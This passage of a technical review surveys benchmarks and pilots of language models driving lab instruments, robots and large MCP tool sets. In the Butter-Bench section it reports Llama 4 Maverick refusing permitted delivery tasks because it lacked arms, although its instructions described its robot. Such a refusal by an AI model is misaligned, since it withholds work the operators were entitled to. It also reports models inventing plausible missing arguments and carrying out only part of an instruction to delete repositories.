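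### What the pilots found

The most detailed results come from QuEra, whose quantum computers need lasers held at exact frequencies. When a disturbance knocks a laser off its frequency, the machine stops until someone restores the "lock". The laser can also settle on a wrong frequency and appear to be locked. A QuEra team had earlier spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, but it handled only the faults the team had anticipated.

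QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company gave the problem to Claude, which worked through MHS on a test system with about $700,000 of equipment. Claude proposed recovery procedures, tried them on the laser and revised them. The team then tested the finished controller on seven kinds of fault, with 100 trials of each. It restored the correct frequency in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took from 0.9 to about 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for a human expert. One condition of the test equipment caused all five failures, and the controller correctly reported each one. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the controller recovered it every time.

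QuEra does not report how the older script would have done on the same 700 trials, so the figures show that the new program is much faster than a person, but not how much it improves on the old script. All the trials took place on one test system. Staff reviewed each step, and a laser specialist stopped Claude more than once from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong.

The finished controller is an ordinary program with no AI in it. Writing it required Claude's abilities, but a much weaker model could start it with one command, just as that model could use an MCP server that a newer model had written.

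Claude also adjusted the twelve settings that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency. Over about 12,500 trial settings, it cut the remaining noise to a fifth. The lock had been failing 1.6 times an hour, a rate that would give about 30 failures in 19 hours. It did not fail during a 19-hour test with the new settings. This work still needs the model while it runs, so the result is weaker evidence about what an older model could do.

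Less detail is available on two other pilots. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler (a machine that measures out and transfers liquids), a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras, which ran on three computers with incompatible interfaces. Their measurements of how samples respond to different doses then ran about three times faster than before. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude ran a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. When foaming samples caused errors, researchers had to steer Claude to recognize a physical fault and not a software bug. Claude had access to the instruments it needed, but it misread the cause of the errors. A note about foam in the reference file might prevent the same mistake, but not mistakes about other unexpected problems.

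All of these pilots used recent versions of Claude, and none was repeated with an older or smaller model. They show that MHS can connect many kinds of instruments, but not how well a model from 2024 would use them.

Outside the MHS pilots, researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland have built a system that lets a language model write control code for trapped-ion experiments. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes a hardware safety gate between the model's code and the equipment. Zhu and Cai judged in August 2026 that robots and automated laboratories had shown "bounded feasibility rather than unattended open-world reliability". QuEra's results fit that description, since the laser ran unattended overnight, but on one machine and within limits that people had set.

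### Butter-Bench

Unlike a fixed laboratory instrument, a robot that moves around an office has to cope with people, packages and stairs. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, built Butter-Bench to test whether language models can plan for such a robot. Sharrock and colleagues chose a small wheeled robot with no arms so that they wouldn't need a separate robot model. The language model had tools to drive, turn, take photographs, view a map, navigate to a point and exchange messages with people. Conventional software handled obstacle avoidance.

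The robot's job was to deliver butter, and the researchers tested five smaller tasks as well as the complete delivery. Each model tried each task five times. Three people operated the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or layout in advance.

| | Find the packages | Notice that the user has moved | Wait for pickup | Plan a long route | Average of all six tasks |
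|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 95% |

People with the same map, camera and driving commands nearly always finished, so most of the models' failures came from how they used the tools. Grok 4 returned to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery, before anyone could take the butter. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, refused some tasks because it had no arms, although its instructions described the kind of robot it was.

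Better instructions did fix one problem. The models steered the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. After that, they tried to avoid stairs but often failed to recognize them in the camera image. Once, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge.

Special training did not raise the score. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which was trained for reasoning about the physical world, averaged 27%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only five attempts per task, small differences between models could be due to chance. The models date from 2025, and later tests with other robots better show what newer models can do.

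### Project Fetch, repeated with a newer model

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day trial in August 2025 in which eight employees with little experience of robots tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The Claude team completed 7 of 8 tasks and the other team 6, and the Claude team took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. The biggest difference was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the team without Claude followed bad advice online and eventually needed a hint. The Claude team's worst moment came when it gave the robot a valid command to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away.

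Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, the newer model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes.

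The robot was already on sale in 2025, so most of this improvement probably came from the new weights, though Anthropic did not hold the rest of the setup fixed. However, the older model, Opus 4.1, might have got further with a working driver, because it failed at making a connection, the step that ROS MCP and MHS are meant to remove.

It would probably not have fetched the ball. Even Opus 4.7 could only get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball clumsily towards the start. People using a hand controller could fetch the ball after some practice, because they could see it drift and adjust at once. The hardware was good enough, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball.

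### Picking things up

The choice of commands matters most when a robot handles objects. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object from one arm to another. At the lowest level, a model had to combine basic functions, such as one that finds an object in an image and one that calculates joint angles. They then added examples of how to use the functions, replaced the functions with ready-made commands, and finally supplied the exact positions of all objects. Average success rose at every step, with no change to any model's weights.

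Ready-made commands limit a model to what their designer anticipated. Feedback is another way to improve performance. Gemini 3 Pro did better with basic functions when it could see the result of its program and try again than it did with ready-made commands and a single attempt. Sending camera images directly to the models lowered their scores, while a text description of the scene, written by a separate vision model, raised them. Text-only models, which cannot use images, can also use such descriptions.

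The same researchers also changed the weights and kept the tools. They took Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small text-only model from 2024, and trained it further in simulation. On a real arm, with 25 attempts at each task, the results were:

| | Lift a cube | Stack two cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 12% |
| After further training | 84% | 76% |
| Program written by experts | 92% | 84% |

The original model could not see, but a tool that located the cube made the otherwise impossible task of lifting it possible, and the model succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts. The experts' programs achieved much more with the tools, and the model closed most of that gap only after training changed its weights. Because the training used these same tasks, the improvement doesn't show that the model became better with robots in general.

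Recent large models need far less help. In *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026), programming agents had only a command line on the robot's computer, the ROS documentation and a few sample programs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 99.0% of trials on the seven tasks from CaP-X, and in almost every trial it wrote its own programs to measure distances and move the arm. On a harder set of tasks with the same interface, success rates were 24.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 72.5% for Opus 5 and 75.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. These trials took place in simulations that paused during the model's reasoning, whereas real objects can keep moving in that time.

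Other tests suggest that the remaining difficulty is mostly physical. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual actions by GPT-6 Astra, which sent robots numerical targets without a separate robot model. Only 0.2% of its failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. The most common failure was a poor grasp in general handling tasks and poor alignment in tasks with tight tolerances. The model often recovered from failed actions, and about half of its successful runs included at least one.

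Open-weight models are further behind. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 182 handling tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8%, while the three open-weight models completed between 9.9% and 20.9%. Qwen-Max, a closed model, completed only 9.3%. Even the best models fail on more realistic work. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three frontier models completed none of 25 test tasks. On easier tasks, success fell as the robots gained joints and other ways to move, and no model exceeded 20% with a robot that had both wheels and an arm.

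A language model can also leave the movement to a robot model. Chu and colleagues compare several such systems on simulated kitchen tasks. A robot model called RLDX-1 succeeded in 30.0% of trials by itself and in 48.6% when Claude Opus 4.7 directed it. The pair succeeded in only 15.0% of trials on multi-step tasks missing from the benchmark's training data, where good planning could not make up for movements the robot model had never learned.

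### What cheaper robots would change

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots of all kinds could do in February 2026. Robots that mainly travel were already in commercial use, delivering food and moving goods around warehouses. Most robots that handle objects were still in the laboratory, except those doing simple jobs in places designed around them. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of demanding tasks that included turning a key. Rivière and Denain expect a large consumer market for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability, even at about $20,000, but no robot on sale could do that when they wrote.

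A lower price helps much less when the robot often fails. If one attempt costs a in machine time, succeeds with probability p and causes damage d when it fails, the average cost of a success is

cost = (a + (1 − p) × d) / p

Suppose a robot lasts five years at 20 hours a day, each attempt takes 15 minutes and a failure breaks $10 worth of goods. Leaving out power, repairs and supervision, the formula gives:

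| Price of robot | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 50% | $15.48 |
| $20,000 | 50% | $10.27 |
| $20,000 | 95% | $0.67 |

In this example, making the robot twenty times cheaper cuts the cost by a third. Raising the success rate to 95% then cuts the remaining cost by over 90%. The robot's price would matter much more if failures did no damage.

Robots' slowness also limits the savings. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, and point out that a robot can work 20 hours a day. Working those hours, a robot can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it takes at most 2.5 times as long.

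### What an unchanged text model gains

A text-only model gains most from machines that report their state in words or numbers and finish each command on their own. It can set an incubator, start a plate reader, run a tested program on a liquid handler or send a delivery robot to a room on its map. Each new driver adds more such tasks, and cheaper machines let more people try them. The model still has to choose the right commands in the right order, so a small model from 2024 is better suited to a three-step procedure than a thirty-step one.

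If the task requires sight, the model needs another program to describe the scene. The model can then use details in the description, such as the position of a cube, but it will miss a problem that nobody thought to have the program check for, such as foam in a sample.

Grasping unfamiliar objects, fitting parts together and controlling a moving ball mostly require new weights, either in the language model or in a robot model that it can call. The main exception is a job that stays the same every day. An engineer or a newer AI model can write a program for that job once, and the old model can then start it with a single command.

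## Experiments that add tools to an unchanged model

Researchers measure how much tools add by giving a model the same tasks with and without them and comparing the scores. Most of these experiments use office, web and programming tasks that the model could already attempt through a browser or a screen, so they show how much a more direct tool raises the chance of success. They do not measure the gain from a tool that makes a job possible for the first time, such as software that controls an incubator.

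### Why one call can beat four clicks

A direct tool helps partly because it replaces several actions with one. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of installing the Visual Studio Code extension autoDocstring. An agent needs at least four steps to do this through the screen, but only one call with a suitable MCP tool.

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9 and that the steps are independent:

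```
four clicks:  0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656
one call:     0.9
```

The tool raises the chance of success from 66% to 90%. It would help more on a longer task, since twelve clicks in a row succeed only 28% of the time. It would help a more reliable model less, since at p = 0.98 four clicks succeed 92% of the time and the tool can add only 6 points.

Real agents recover from some wrong clicks, so the gap is probably smaller. They may also do worse with the tool, since they have to choose the right tool and the right arguments. But in the first example, the call only has to succeed more than 66% of the time to beat the clicks.

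An experiment by Yan and colleagues shows how much task length matters. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 201 desktop tasks of MCPWorld with three sets of tools: screen control and a command line, MCP tools alone, and all of these together.

| Steps a person needs on the screen | Screen only | MCP tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
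| More than 10 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All tasks | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

Giving the model the tools as well as the screen made no difference on the shortest tasks but raised success on the longest by about 16 percentage points, equivalent to seven more tasks out of 45. Some of this gain came from speed. Each attempt was limited to five minutes, and timeouts caused 19% of failures with the screen alone but only 2% with the screen and tools.

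The model scored 22 points lower with the tools alone than with both the tools and the screen, and 17 points lower than with the screen alone. Nearly half of its tools-only failures happened because no tool existed for something the task required. This is a reason to keep the browser or screen as a fallback when connecting an old model to a new MCP server.

### OSWorld-MCP

Yan and colleagues tested one model, and Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with six, on 361 desktop tasks in programs such as a spreadsheet, a word processor and a code editor. In one condition, the models could use only the mouse and keyboard. In the other, they could also call 158 MCP tools, choosing between tools and clicks at every step. The scores are averages over three runs, with a limit of 15 or 50 steps.

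| Model | 15 steps, screen only | 15 steps, with tools | 50 steps, screen only | 50 steps, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 35.3% | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4% | 31.3% | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 20.5% | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.4% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 14.8% |

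The tools more than doubled o3's score when it was limited to 15 steps. Without them, o3 used 14.0 of its 15 steps on average, so it must often have run out. But the step limit cannot explain the whole gain, because the tools also nearly doubled o3's score when the limit was 50 steps.

Comparing two groups of tasks helps check whether the tools caused the improvement. Reviewers judged that at least one tool would shorten the work in 250 of the tasks and that none would in the other 111. At 50 steps, o3's score rose from 10.7% to 28.9% on the 250 tasks and fell from 17.4% to 16.8% on the 111. A gain caused by a change in the prompt should have appeared in both groups.

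The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B fails this check. At 50 steps, its score fell slightly on the tasks that suited the tools, from 12.3% to 11.7%, and rose on the others, so the tools probably contributed little to its small overall gain. Qwen3-VL, a later model from the same family, gained about 5 points on both groups of tasks.

Some of the tools came from answers to the test. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code for every task, kept the 72 programs that worked and turned each one into a tool. They added 192 tools from existing servers, and reviewers then removed duplicates and tools that fitted only one task, which left 158. This screening reduces the advantage of taking tools from test answers but doesn't remove it. An ordinary server would probably have fewer tools that suit the user's task so well, so everyday gains are likely to be smaller. o3 does not seem to have benefited from having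 written some of the tools, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly more.

The harness also helped by listing only the tools for the program in use. With all 158 tools listed at once, Gemini's score at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, which was still twice its score with the screen alone.

The size of the gain also depends on how well the model does without tools, which varies with the setup it runs in. Jia and colleagues ran all six models in a setup designed for a different agent, and acknowledge that this may have changed some scores. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 4 Sonnet's score with tools against a published screen-only run from another setup, and found a loss of 4 points instead of a gain. The gains of 12 to 14 points for o3 and Gemini are harder to dismiss, but they partly reflect how poorly both models handled the screen in Jia and colleagues' setup.

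### A simulated company with 18,505 tools

Connecting a model to a whole company's software involves far more than 158 tools. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, built from an earlier simulation of a small software firm. The firm has real programs for storing code, managing projects, sharing files and chatting, and language models play the employees. In one task, the agent must find a reported problem on the code site GitLab, ask a colleague about it over chat and post a reply.

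The original simulation was designed for agents with a browser. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues turned the programs' functions into MCP tools and added Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, which alone accounts for 16,837 of the 18,505 tools. They then ran six models on 175 of the firm's tasks under three conditions:

- **Browser.** The model used a text-based web browser.
- **Tool search.** The model had no browser. It described what it needed, and a search function returned the best matches, five by default.
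- **Right tools supplied.** The model received a small set of tools that the researchers had worked out in advance for that task, 6.5 on average.

The model could also run code and shell commands. It could earn up to half of each task's score for partial progress, and earned the other half only if it completed the whole task.

| Model | Browser | Tool search | Right tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
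| GPT-5 | 50.24 | 52.32 | 54.45 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45.06 | 48.79 | 56.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.16 | 48.68 | 57.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.36 | 32.11 | 49.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.71 | 37.10 | 46.76 |
| o3 | 30.53 | 45.39 | 50.63 |
| Average | 38.68 | 44.07 | 52.47 |
| Best minus worst | 19.71 | 20.21 | 10.50 |

Supplying the right tools raised the average score by 13.8 points, and tool search raised it by 5.4. The largest changes are far too large to come from luck on a few tasks. For example, o3 fully completed 40 tasks with the browser, 65 with tool search and 71 with the right tools. Small changes, such as GPT-5's increase from 70 completed tasks with the browser to 74 with tool search, are less certain.

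The tools also cut the average cost of a task from $4.18 with the browser to $1.89 with the right tools and $2.12 with tool search, because a model that calls a function doesn't have to read whole web pages. The savings could pay for more attempts with the same model.

Parts of the setup favoured the tools. The browser showed only text and the researchers switched off the models' vision, so an agent that could see the pages might have scored higher with a browser. The researchers also made sure the tools could complete every task, adding a necessary function that the official server for the project management program lacked. Mastouri and colleagues found that real servers have many such gaps.

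Other changes could have raised or lowered the scores. The researchers replaced the web addresses in many of the original tasks with descriptions, dropped some checkpoints that depended on those addresses, and gave the models slightly different instructions in each condition. The 175-task runs also used an earlier Azure server with about 13,000 tools, so the models searched through roughly 14,700 tools instead of 18,505. None of these tasks needed Azure, so its tools only added irrelevant options to the search.

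Another comparison suggests that models do better on websites when they don't have to navigate pages, whether or not they use MCP. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, a technical report from 2025, tested agents on product searches and other web tasks. Agents that browsed the pages scored 9 points lower on average than agents that used MCP, a similar interface called NLWeb, or a searchable index of the sites' content. The score, F1, combines how many of the right items an agent found with how many of its answers were right. The index only requires that a site let a program copy its pages, so a model can get some of this benefit on sites that offer no tools.

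### Reading the table both ways

In the table from TheMCPCompany, the models' scores differ less when the right tools are supplied than when the models use a browser. The best model leads the worst by 19.7 points with a browser and by 10.5 points with the tools. That 10.5-point gap is smaller than the 13.8 points that the tools add on average. The standard deviation of all six scores also falls by about half, from 7.3 to 3.8.

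Tools can therefore make up for much of the difference between two models. With the right tools, GPT-5-mini scored 49.33, almost as high as the stronger GPT-5 with a browser. GPT-4.1 scored lowest of the models given the right tools, but still higher than every model with a browser except GPT-5.

With tool search, however, the gap between the best and worst models was 20.2 points, slightly wider than with the browser. GPT-5 lost only about 2 points when it had to find the tools itself, while GPT-5-mini lost 17 and fell below its own browser score. When the researchers supplied the right tools, they did part of the model's job by working out which functions each task required. The ability to do that is a large part of what distinguishes a strong model from a weak one.

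OSWorld-MCP gives a similar result, because its models also had to choose their own tools, though from much shorter lists. At 50 steps, tools added an average of 6.7 points, while the gap between the best and worst models was 27.3 points without tools and 28.5 with them. Claude 4 Sonnet using only a screen scored 15 points higher than o3 with tools.

Which comparison applies to an old model depends on how its owner uses it. A company that has the model process five kinds of invoice every day can choose the tools by hand once, and may get gains like those from supplying the right tools. A general assistant that receives a different request each time has to search for tools, so its gains are likely to be smaller and to depend more on the model's weights.

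The gap between the best and worst models also depends on which models are compared. TheMCPCompany tested six, all released between April and August 2025. A model from 2023 would probably have scored lower and widened the gap. The comparison therefore cannot show whether several years of improvement in model weights would add more than several years of improvement in tools.

### Finding a tool among thousands

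Searching for tools takes some reasoning, because a task's description rarely resembles the descriptions of the tools it needs. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used the task description as the search query, the top 20 results contained only 16% of the right tools. GPT-4.1 found 45% while retrieving fewer tools, because it broke the task into parts and searched for each one. Stronger models also searched for tools that could supply the inputs required by the tools they had already found. After finding a tool for sending chat messages that required a username, one model searched for a tool to look up the username.

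A better search function can help some unchanged models but not others. Replacing the component that matches queries to tools raised GPT-4.1's score from 37.1 to 41.4 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 32.1 to 30.5.

Finding the tools was only part of the difficulty, even for GPT-4.1. The researchers examined 24 tasks that it completed when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. It failed to find the tools and gave up in only three. In eight, it used a similar tool instead, such as one that posted in a group channel when the task called for a private message. In most of the others, it found the right tools but ignored part of its instructions. For example, when asked to delete every code repository, it deleted only some. The researchers suspect that the search results distracted the model by making its input longer.

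### Azure, where the tools were not enough

Azure was a much more complicated system for the models to operate. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues wrote ten simple tasks, such as deleting a particular virtual machine, and seven composite ones, such as repairing a broken application. They report results only for tool search, so the tasks show how the models performed when they had a tool for every operation they needed, but not how much the tools added.

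| Model | Simple tasks solved | Composite tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9 of 10 | 1 of 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 7 |
| o3 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 of 10 | 0 of 7 |

In one composite task, a to-do list application was stuck on its loading screen because its database used a different version of an interface from the one the application expected. A model had tools for each step of the fix, which was to read the application's error log, change the version setting and restart the application. GPT-5 never found the tool for reading the log. It misdiagnosed the problem as one of passwords and permissions, and changed those settings until its budget ran out. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the incompatibility but kept changing the application's settings instead of the database's.

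In another task, GPT-5 could not create a web application because the account had reached its limit in one region, and it did not try another. The models also often failed to check whether their repairs had worked. More tools would not have fixed these mistakes, though written instructions for diagnosing faults might have prevented some of them. Seven composite tasks are too few to distinguish well between the stronger models. All six models date from 2025.

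### Whether weaker models gain more

The step-count calculation suggests that tools should help error-prone models most. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026) found this pattern in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*. They gave two models a set of 13 tools and then their own set of 42, called OpenTools. The tools included web search, calculation and image analysis. The tests covered puzzles, mathematics, science, medicine and "agent" tasks, which require outside information or actions. The table gives the scores with the ReAct method, which alternates reasoning with tool calls.

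| | No tools | 13 tools | 42 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, average | 42.2 | 49.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, average | 73.5 | 74.2 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, agent tasks | 5.5 | 14.2 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, agent tasks | 21.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

With 42 tools, the older GPT-4o mini gained 16 points on average and GPT-5 mini gained under 5. GPT-5 mini could answer most of the science and mathematics questions without tools. It couldn't complete most of the agent tasks without them, and it gained more on those tasks than GPT-4o mini did. GPT-4o mini with 42 tools also beat GPT-5 mini without tools on the agent tasks, but its average across all tasks was still 15 points lower.

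Dang and colleagues chose a subset of the tools to suit each kind of task, so the models did not have to search the whole set. Seven of the 42 tools work by prompting a language model, which means not all of the gain comes from conventional software.

*The Tool Illusion* (2026) cites one earlier study of web agents in which weaker models gained more from tools and another in which stronger models did. The disagreement may be partly due to who selects the tools, because a weaker model makes more errors that a tool could prevent but is also more likely to choose the wrong tool. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-5-mini gained 16 points when the researchers chose its tools and lost 1 point when it had to find them itself, while GPT-5 gained a little in both cases.

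### Tests with models from 2026

Newer models still benefit from better tools, though the best recent test compares two interfaces rather than a model with and without tools. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a command line, screen control and access to the accessibility tree. An agent can send several actions in one call, such as ticking a box and waiting until the program registers it, and the reply lists what changed on the screen. They compared their interface with CUA Driver, an existing one that offers the same three kinds of control but requires separate calls to check results.

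| Model | CUA Driver | Hybrid Computer Use | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.9 | 74.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.7 | 67.6 | 12.9 |

These scores come from OSWorld, on which OSWorld-MCP is based. Each model used the same weights and harness with both interfaces. The weakest model gained the most, and the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 14.0 to 9.1 points. The harness and amount of reasoning differed between models, so the gap does not reflect their weights alone.

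GPT-5.4 needed 30% fewer steps with the new interface, which fits the explanation that fewer steps leave fewer chances to fail. Removing access to the accessibility tree lowered its score by 2.8 points. Removing screen control made no clear difference to its score, but the model then needed more steps. Written instructions reduced the share of calls that the interface rejected as malformed from 17.4% to 1.4%. Wang and colleagues later revised the interface and the instructions, and GPT-5.4 gained another 4.4 points with no new training.

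Results for small open-weight models are mixed. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-VL, each with 8 billion weights, on OSWorld-MCP. Over five runs, tools raised the score of the version that reasons in writing before it acts from 30.5% to 34.5%, but lowered the other version's score by 5.9 points. The form of a tool can matter as much as its function. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave Qwen3-14B the same capabilities through MCP and through a command line. With MCP, the model scored 36.6 points lower than with the command line on a test of household tasks in a text-based world, but 4.9 points higher on a shopping test.

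GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model that Wang and colleagues tested with both interfaces. They tested it on OSWorld 2.0, a newer and harder set of long tasks. The better interface raised its average score, which includes partial credit, from 68.8% to 72.4%, but the share of tasks it finished completely rose only from 31.5% to 32.4%.

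## When added tools go unused or do harm

A model can do worse after its owner connects more tools, even when every tool works. Tool descriptions and results take up space in the model's input, leaving less for the task. Models can also confuse similar tools, and they sometimes ignore a tool they need or call one they don't. The owner of a frozen model can't fix these problems through training, but can change the model's input.

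### Descriptions and results that fill the context

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an assistant connected to five MCP servers. The descriptions of GitHub's 35 tools take up about 26,000 tokens, and those of Slack's 11 take up 21,000. All 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens, which is more than fits in Llama 3.1's context window.

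A tool's results can be much longer than its description. Microsoft's study *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* started 1,470 servers and had GPT-4.1 call their tools. The median tool returned 98 tokens, but one returned an average of 557,766. The table shows how many of the 1,312 tools that ran successfully would overflow a model's context with a single result.

| Model | Context limit (tokens) | Tools whose result would not fit |
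|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 1 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 16 |
| Qwen3 | 32,000 | 56 |
| Phi-4 | 16,000 | 93 |

A server can work well with a large new model and fail with a small or old one. The host can shorten long results, but it may cut the line the model needs.

Some results are short but useless. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 tool replies without an error flag described errors. One web search tool replied only "error: job", which doesn't identify anything a model could correct. Some of these failures may have occurred because the researchers had no login for the service, so a real user might see fewer.

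### Choosing among similar tools

Microsoft found tools named `search` on 32 servers, along with others named `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`. Even when the host makes every name unique, the model has to choose which search tool to use.

Different kinds of tools can also interfere with each other. Suppose an agent can reach a GitHub project through a browser, a command line and an MCP server. If it switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version. The agent may then edit the wrong version even though every tool call succeeded.

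*JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three models chose from long lists of tools. It compared each model's calls on 121 test requests with reference answers, and counted a call as fully correct if it had the right tool and the right arguments.

| Model | Right tool, 500 tools | Right tool, 1,000 tools | Fully correct, 500 tools | Fully correct, 1,000 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
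| GPT-4o mini | 63.8% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| o3-mini | 70.8% | 58.9% | 59.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 67.7% | 62.7% | 62.4% |

Doubling the list of tools lowered o3-mini's score by 12 points for choosing the right tool and by 8 points for fully correct calls. GPT-5 also chose the right tool less often with the longer list, but it made almost as many fully correct calls as before. The test compared each call with a reference answer and did not run the tools, so a model lost credit for choosing a different tool even if that tool would have worked. One pair of tools, `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`, had overlapping descriptions.

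With fewer tools, the main problem becomes getting the call's arguments right. On a separate set of 124 business tools, GPT-4o mini picked the right tool 87% of the time but got the whole call right only 47% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes one cause, which is that models tend to invent a plausible value when a request leaves out a required detail instead of asking for it.

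### Tools that models ignore or call needlessly

For their MCPGAUGE test, Song, Zhong and colleagues (*Help or Hurdle?*, 2025) wrote 160 questions that require a lookup, for example about the current weather, and gave six models access to 30 sets of tools. In their first replies, GPT-4 called a suitable tool for 10% of the questions, Claude 4 for 38% and Llama 4 for all of them. After a follow-up message, GPT-4 reached 34% and Claude 4 86%. An explicit instruction in the first message to use the tools did not work reliably. Qwen2.5 followed it only 6% of the time, but 88% of the time after a follow-up. A harness could send such a follow-up automatically, without any change to the model.

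The same researchers then tested the models on 25 existing sets of questions, including school exams, sentence completion and short programming problems. Performance fell by an average of 9.5% when the models used tools. Qwen2.5's score on one set of Python problems fell from 79% to 38%. However, GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65%.

The tools also made the models process far more input. Claude 4's input on the sentence-completion questions grew more than 200-fold, from 0.04 million tokens to 9.46 million.

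Most of these questions need no lookup, but Song and colleagues told the models to use tools anyway and counted only the runs in which a model did. The results therefore show that an unnecessary search can do harm, but not how often a model would make one if tool use were optional.

### Tool calls that change nothing

A model may also call a tool and answer correctly without the call having helped. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph. The agent wrote a program that only displayed the same photograph again, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly at once.

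The study tested two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, whose developers had trained them to write code that crops images or does calculations. Each agent ran normally and then with an instruction not to write code. The table covers the problems on which the agents called a tool.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
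| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The tools corrected about as many wrong answers as they caused. Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model that never used tools. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% could also be solved by at least one of the separate model and DeepEyesV2 without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These percentages somewhat favor the no-tool side, which had two chances at each problem. The study also covers only two agents, and in every task the agent already had the picture it needed. A tool that fetches a bank balance or sends an email would give very different results.

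### A simulator that helped five models and hurt a sixth

Tools add much more when the task requires a calculation that the model can't do itself. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. The PHREEQC program simulates this chemistry, for example to predict whether minerals will clog a geothermal well. The models had to write an input file, run the simulator, find the relevant number in its output and choose one of four answers, all within 24 steps.

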